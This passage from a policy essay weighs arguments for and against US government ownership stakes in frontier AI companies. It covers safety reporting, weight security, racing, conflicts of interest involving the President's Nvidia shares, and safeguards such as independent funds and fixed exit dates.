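Dangerous abilities can appear during training, long before release, and the technical staff will notice them first. Hastings-Woodhouse would have them report at regular intervals, whenever the computing used grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on a preset list. For emergencies she points to CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence messages. In its first year it cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The improvement came from rules about who sends what to whom,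 and a government can impose such rules on a company it doesn't own.

The second argument is that a public owner could insist on better security and hold back a dangerous model. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. She also wants Congress to give a board of technical experts the legal authority to approve or refuse new training runs, which an owner of 5% of the shares does not have.

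Public control might also reduce the pressure to race, because a company that pauses on its own can lose customers to one that doesn't. To remove that pressure, the government would need control of every leading developer, or some way to stop training elsewhere. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the President might use the Defense Production Act to take up enough of the chip supply that nobody outside the government's project could train a frontier model. This would not require the government to buy shares in any company, but it is disputed whether the Act allows it.

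The last argument is that elected governments should control a technology with military uses. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government holding a model's weights can use the model on its own terms, whatever the supplier's policies. His preprint also claims that open-weight models have reached frontier performance, which the British and American tests on browser flaws contradict, at least for hacking. But he is right that holding the weights matters for control. A government could get a copy through a purchase contract, but not simply by owning 5% of OpenAI's shares.

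| Argument for ownership | What the government would need | Does a passive 5% stake provide it? | Could a law or contract provide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside information | Reporting duties, or at least a board seat | No | Yes |
| Security and release | Authority over sites, training and release | No | Yes |
| Less racing | Control of all leading developers | No | Partly, through limits that bind them all |
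| Military control | A copy of the weights and computers to run it | No | Yes |

Belfield's paper supports the last column. It first sets out rules for privately owned developers: risk assessments before large training runs, stricter security, audits of data centres, and official permission to release high-risk models. A developer that refused to comply could lose access to advanced chips. Beyond these rules, the joint project would mainly end competition among its members and add protection by state security services.

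A national project would also add risks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a US national project with leaving development mostly to private companies. Barnett and Scher write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks the present course is likely to end in human extinction and favours an international halt. In their ratings, a national project lowers the risk of misuse from high to low but raises the risks of war and of lasting authoritarian rule from medium to high. The risk of losing control of the AI stays high. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that ending a race between companies may only speed up one between countries.

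### What an owner stands to lose

Suppose the public owns 5% of OpenAI at its March valuation of $852 billion, and officials delay a model they consider risky. If the delay cuts the company's value by 10%, or $85.2 billion, the public stake loses about $4.3 billion. If the public owned half the company, as Senator Sanders proposes, its stake would lose $42.6 billion.

The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, or $4.3 billion every five hours or so, so a Treasury official could reasonably ignore the loss. Politicians may find that harder. CBS News' *Trump owned millions in Nvidia stock as he pressed chip giant* reports that after Nvidia's shares jumped on Jensen Huang's reinstatement, President Trump told the Wall Street Journal that the market's response "really shows the decision was right". Nobody will see the harm that the delay prevented, but a President who judges decisions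 by the share price will notice a 10% fall in a company the public partly owns.

The government already gains when companies do well, because it taxes their profits at 21%, about four times the share a 5% stake would give it. That tax applies to every company, so if OpenAI's customers move to Anthropic, the Treasury can collect from Anthropic the tax it loses from OpenAI. But owning shares in OpenAI alone would give the government a reason to want OpenAI to beat Anthropic.

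In *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders's Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026), Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute argues that an owner can't be a neutral regulator. He strengthens the argument by pointing out that Washington also buys from AI companies, investigates them and can prosecute them. The problem already exists in chips, where the Commerce Department owns shares in Intel and rules on export licences for AMD, Intel's main competitor in processors.

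A federal stake would also give foreign customers a reason to distrust an AI firm, because they send its models things like source code and legal correspondence. State ownership does not always put customers off. France, Germany and Spain together own about a quarter of Airbus, which sells airliners all over the world, but airlines don't send Airbus that kind of material. The shutdown of Anthropic's models in June had already shown allied countries that Washington could cut them off without owning any of the company. A federal stake would give them one more reason to look for a supplier elsewhere, though probably not the main one.

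The most serious objection to government ownership is that it could give a President too much power. A President can already refuse export licences, block foreign takeovers and withhold contracts. If he also controlled votes and board seats at the leading developers, he could influence what their models refuse to do and who may use them. Barnett and Scher list authoritarian power grabs among the dangers of a national project, and Hastings-Woodhouse wants a response plan for power grabs from inside. A passive stake adds little to this danger. Trump helped to get Huang reinstated when the government owned no part of Nvidia.

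### An export licence, a delayed model and a stolen one

The effect of ownership depends on the decision. Suppose Nvidia asks for a licence to sell $10 billion of chips a year in China and would keep $4 billion in profit after paying the government its 25%. A government with 5% of Nvidia would have a claim on $200 million of that profit. It would collect $2.5 billion from the 25% charge, more than 12 times as much. The government therefore has a strong financial reason to approve the sale already, and the stake would only add to it. (The figures for sales and profit are invented.)

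Export officials can already demand records from a company that wants a licence. A government director on the company's board might help by asking about odd orders before the chips leave. If the officials lack the staff to read the records, though, one director would not make up for the shortage.

Early knowledge matters more when a model is risky. A director could hear about worrying test results while there was still time to act, and would have one vote on what to do. However, officials persuaded OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 without holding a board seat or shares, and a legal duty to report test results would cover every developer at once. A passive stake would leave officials with the $4.3 billion loss and no early warning. The half share in the Sanders bill would give them real power to delay a launch, but using it would bring a loss ten times as large.

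A large government stake in an AI company weakens fines as a deterrent to hiding security breaches. If thieves copy a developer's weights and the company hides the theft for six months, a regulator might consider a $1 billion fine. A government with a 5% stake would collect $1 billion and lose $50 million as a shareholder, so it would still have good reason to fine the company. With a 50% stake, it would lose $500 million as a shareholder, and the private owners would bear only half of the fine.

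News of the theft could cost the owners far more than the fine. If it cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the 5% stake would again lose about $4.3 billion. A government holding that stake would be tempted to settle the matter quietly, especially if a government director had approved the security budget. Taiwan prosecuted the theft of TSMC secrets while its state fund held TSMC shares, but TSMC was the victim in that case. It would be harder for a government to penalize a company it partly owns for careless security.

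### Favours and pressure in the present portfolio

The pressure on Intel is the best-documented case. Intel's notes on the Commerce Department's threats and offers of help show that officials were willing to mix the government's roles, but they are not evidence that officials later relaxed any rules for Intel.

Trilogy Metals, a mining company, provides a closer test. It has deposits in a remote part of Alaska and needs a road to reach them. In October 2025 the administration announced its 10% stake in Trilogy together with its approval of the road, which the Biden administration had rejected. Although the timing suggests that the government was helping its own investment, the approval might well have come anyway, because the first Trump administration had approved the same road in 2020, when the government held no stake. Democrats complain that nothing prevents the government's stakes from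 influencing such permits, CBS News reports, and some have asked for documents on Trilogy, MP Materials and Lithium Americas.

Other allegations concern the President's family. 1789 Capital, an investment firm, took on Donald Trump Jr. as a partner days after his father's re-election. Congressional investigators quoted in NPR's *Democrats probe whether Trump Jr.-aligned businesses benefit from government access* (2026) say the assets it manages have since grown from $150 million to $3 billion. They want to know whether political access helped the firm's companies win contracts and regulatory approvals. Trump Jr. says he tells foreign investors that he has nothing to do with government, and the firm's lawyer says the investigators have the facts wrong.

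Hadrian, a manufacturer, received nearly $1 billion in military commitments in March 2026. NPR dates 1789's first investment in the company to July 2025, but IBTimes UK's *Trump Jr.'s Investment Firm Faces Expanded Probe* reports the investigators' claim that 1789 bought its stake in January 2026, two months before the awards. A January purchase would raise a more pointed question about what 1789 knew. In either case, the inquiry is about contracts and approvals, and would be just as necessary if the government owned no shares in any company.

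The government's stakes also create a political risk for the companies. Political Wire's *Democrats Eye Trump's Stakes in Companies* (2026) quotes a CNBC report that Democrats will closely examine companies that sought the President's favour. Fortune's *Trump backlash adds new risks to the stocks the government owns* (2026) reports that market strategists see a growing risk that the government's holdings will face challenges in Washington and the courts.

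### The President's own Nvidia shares

The President's personal holdings are a separate conflict of interest, and a federal stake in Nvidia would make it worse. IBTimes UK's *Trump's NVIDIA Stake Idea Puts His Estimated $6M-$71M Stock Holdings in Focus* dates his $13 million to $58 million of Nvidia stock to the beginning of 2025, but CBS News dates it to the end of that year, which is probably right. The IBTimes article also reports a Washington Post estimate of $6 million to $71 million for 23 September 2026. Adjusting the end-of-2025 range for his reported 2026 purchases and sales gives almost exactly the Post's estimate.

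CNBC counted 103 Nvidia trades in Trump's accounts, worth up to $97.5 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's accounts made 103 Nvidia trades worth up to $97.5M*). CBS News estimated that his shares gained between $1.3 million and $14.8 million on the day Huang returned. The range is wide because officials disclose trades in broad bands.

The White House says that the outside managers' choices mirror indexes such as the Schwab 1000, and that neither the President nor his family can influence them. Index tracking would explain a large number of trades in a company as big as Nvidia. Eric Trump said the family's assets are in a blind trust, according to Fortune (2026). That seems to be wrong for the President's portfolio. NOTUS explains that it doesn't meet the definition because he has certified that he knows what is in it.

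If Trump's investment managers are independent, that would rebut the charge that he picks trades using what he knows as President, but not the charge that he knows he owns Nvidia shares when he decides what Nvidia may export. DeHaven (2026) makes this argument in *Trump's Personal Investments and Government by Deal*, while accepting that the disclosures don't prove Trump timed any investment. Trump replies that there would be "nothing illegal" even if he had known about the trades, and that a President can't withdraw from every decision that might affect his finances, according to Axios' *Democrats plot subpoena storm over Trump's $2 billion gold rush* (2026).

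Trump is right about the law. The federal rule that keeps officials out of matters in which they have a financial interest does not cover the President, the Vice President or members of Congress. Richard Painter, a former White House ethics lawyer, told CBS News that he wants Congress to change this. Trump also has a point about withdrawal, since only a President can make many of the decisions that come to the office. Selling the shares or moving the money into broad funds would be more practical than withdrawing.

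The sums are small compared with Trump's fortune, which Forbes puts at more than $6 billion, so greed alone would be a weak explanation of his policy toward Nvidia. Still, news of a federal purchase could raise the value of his shares. Nvidia rose more than 3% before the market opened on the day Semafor reported the idea, according to The Business Times, though investors had other news about the company that week. Zeballos-Roig's *Trump cites his own Nvidia stock* treats Trump's remark about an insider-trading lawsuit as an apparent reference to these holdings, but the remark was vague and could instead refer to the government's inside knowledge.

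Congress will have more power to investigate when Democrats take control on 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists what members say they will look into. Four senior House Democrats have asked Trump to provide, by 8 December, the White House's communications with Nvidia's board between Huang's resignation and his return. Senator Ruben Gallego wants to know who took positions in the shares before the announcement. Some Republicans have questions too, including Senator John Curtis, who asked who in the government had "weighed in".

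Democrats also plan to investigate Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the Nvidia ties of Cantor Fitzgerald, the firm he used to run, according to Political Wire's *House Democrats Cast Wide Net* (2026). The firm, which his sons now control, reported in September that it held about one million Nvidia shares for clients, but Lutnick's own disclosures list none. Northey and Bikales (2026) report in *Democrats' post-midterm war plan* that Democrats will also examine federally backed mining deals for links to the Trump family.

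These inquiries may not end the practice of taking stakes. *Democrats debate taking a page from Trump's economic playbook* (Harder, 2026) reports that some Democrats are considering whether to copy it. The idea already had support on the party's left in 2022, when Senators Sanders and Warren proposed an amendment under which chipmakers would give the government shares, warrants or senior debt in return for subsidies. The amendment failed.

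### Could safeguards fix the conflict?

Congress could require the government to hold only non-voting shares. This would keep officials from using votes to steer a company, but it would not remove the financial conflict, because strict regulation lowers the value of non-voting shares as much as that of ordinary ones. The government would also lose the influence that supporters of ownership want it to have. Intel's deal is already close to a non-voting arrangement, since the Commerce Department must usually vote with the board.

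An independent fund would separate the people who hold the shares from those who write the rules. Its managers could have fixed terms and no access to licensing decisions, which would help prevent insider trading. But managers who can't talk to regulators also can't pass on what they learn inside the company. Regulators would still know what the fund owns, and a President who wanted the fund's value to rise could pressure them directly. Protection against dismissal, like that in the Sanders bill, helps only if the courts uphold it.

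Equal stakes in all the leading developers would reduce favouritism the most. If a delay costs OpenAI $85.2 billion and its rivals gain $60 billion from the customers who leave, a fund with 5% of each company loses about $1.3 billion, while a 5% stake in OpenAI alone would lose about $4.3 billion. But a safety rule that slows every developer would reduce the value of all the fund's holdings. The fund would also give the government a reason to protect these companies from start-ups and free open-weight models, in which it would own nothing.

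Disclosure is the easiest remedy and would be useful, because published counts of federal stakes range from 40 to 49. It lets voters and judges see a conflict but does not remove it. A disclosure rule also depends on the executive's cooperation. On 20 November Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House when Congress asks about their government work, and to follow instructions on withholding material that officials consider privileged. Companies that disobey could lose contracts. The administration says it is protecting confidential information, but Representative Jamie Raskin, who leads the 1789 inquiry, calls the order unlawful.

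A fixed exit date would answer Klaassen's complaint that the recent stakes have no exit strategy, and would limit how long the conflict of interest lasts. But it could worsen the conflict just before the deadline. If officials must sell by June 2030, a strict ruling in May would reduce what the Treasury receives, while waiting until July to issue it would not. Investors might also hold off until the deadline in the hope of a low price. Selling a twentieth of the stake every quarter for five years would reduce both problems. Officials could still time sales around export decisions that buyers didn't know were coming, unless the law fixed the dates and amounts of the sales in advance.
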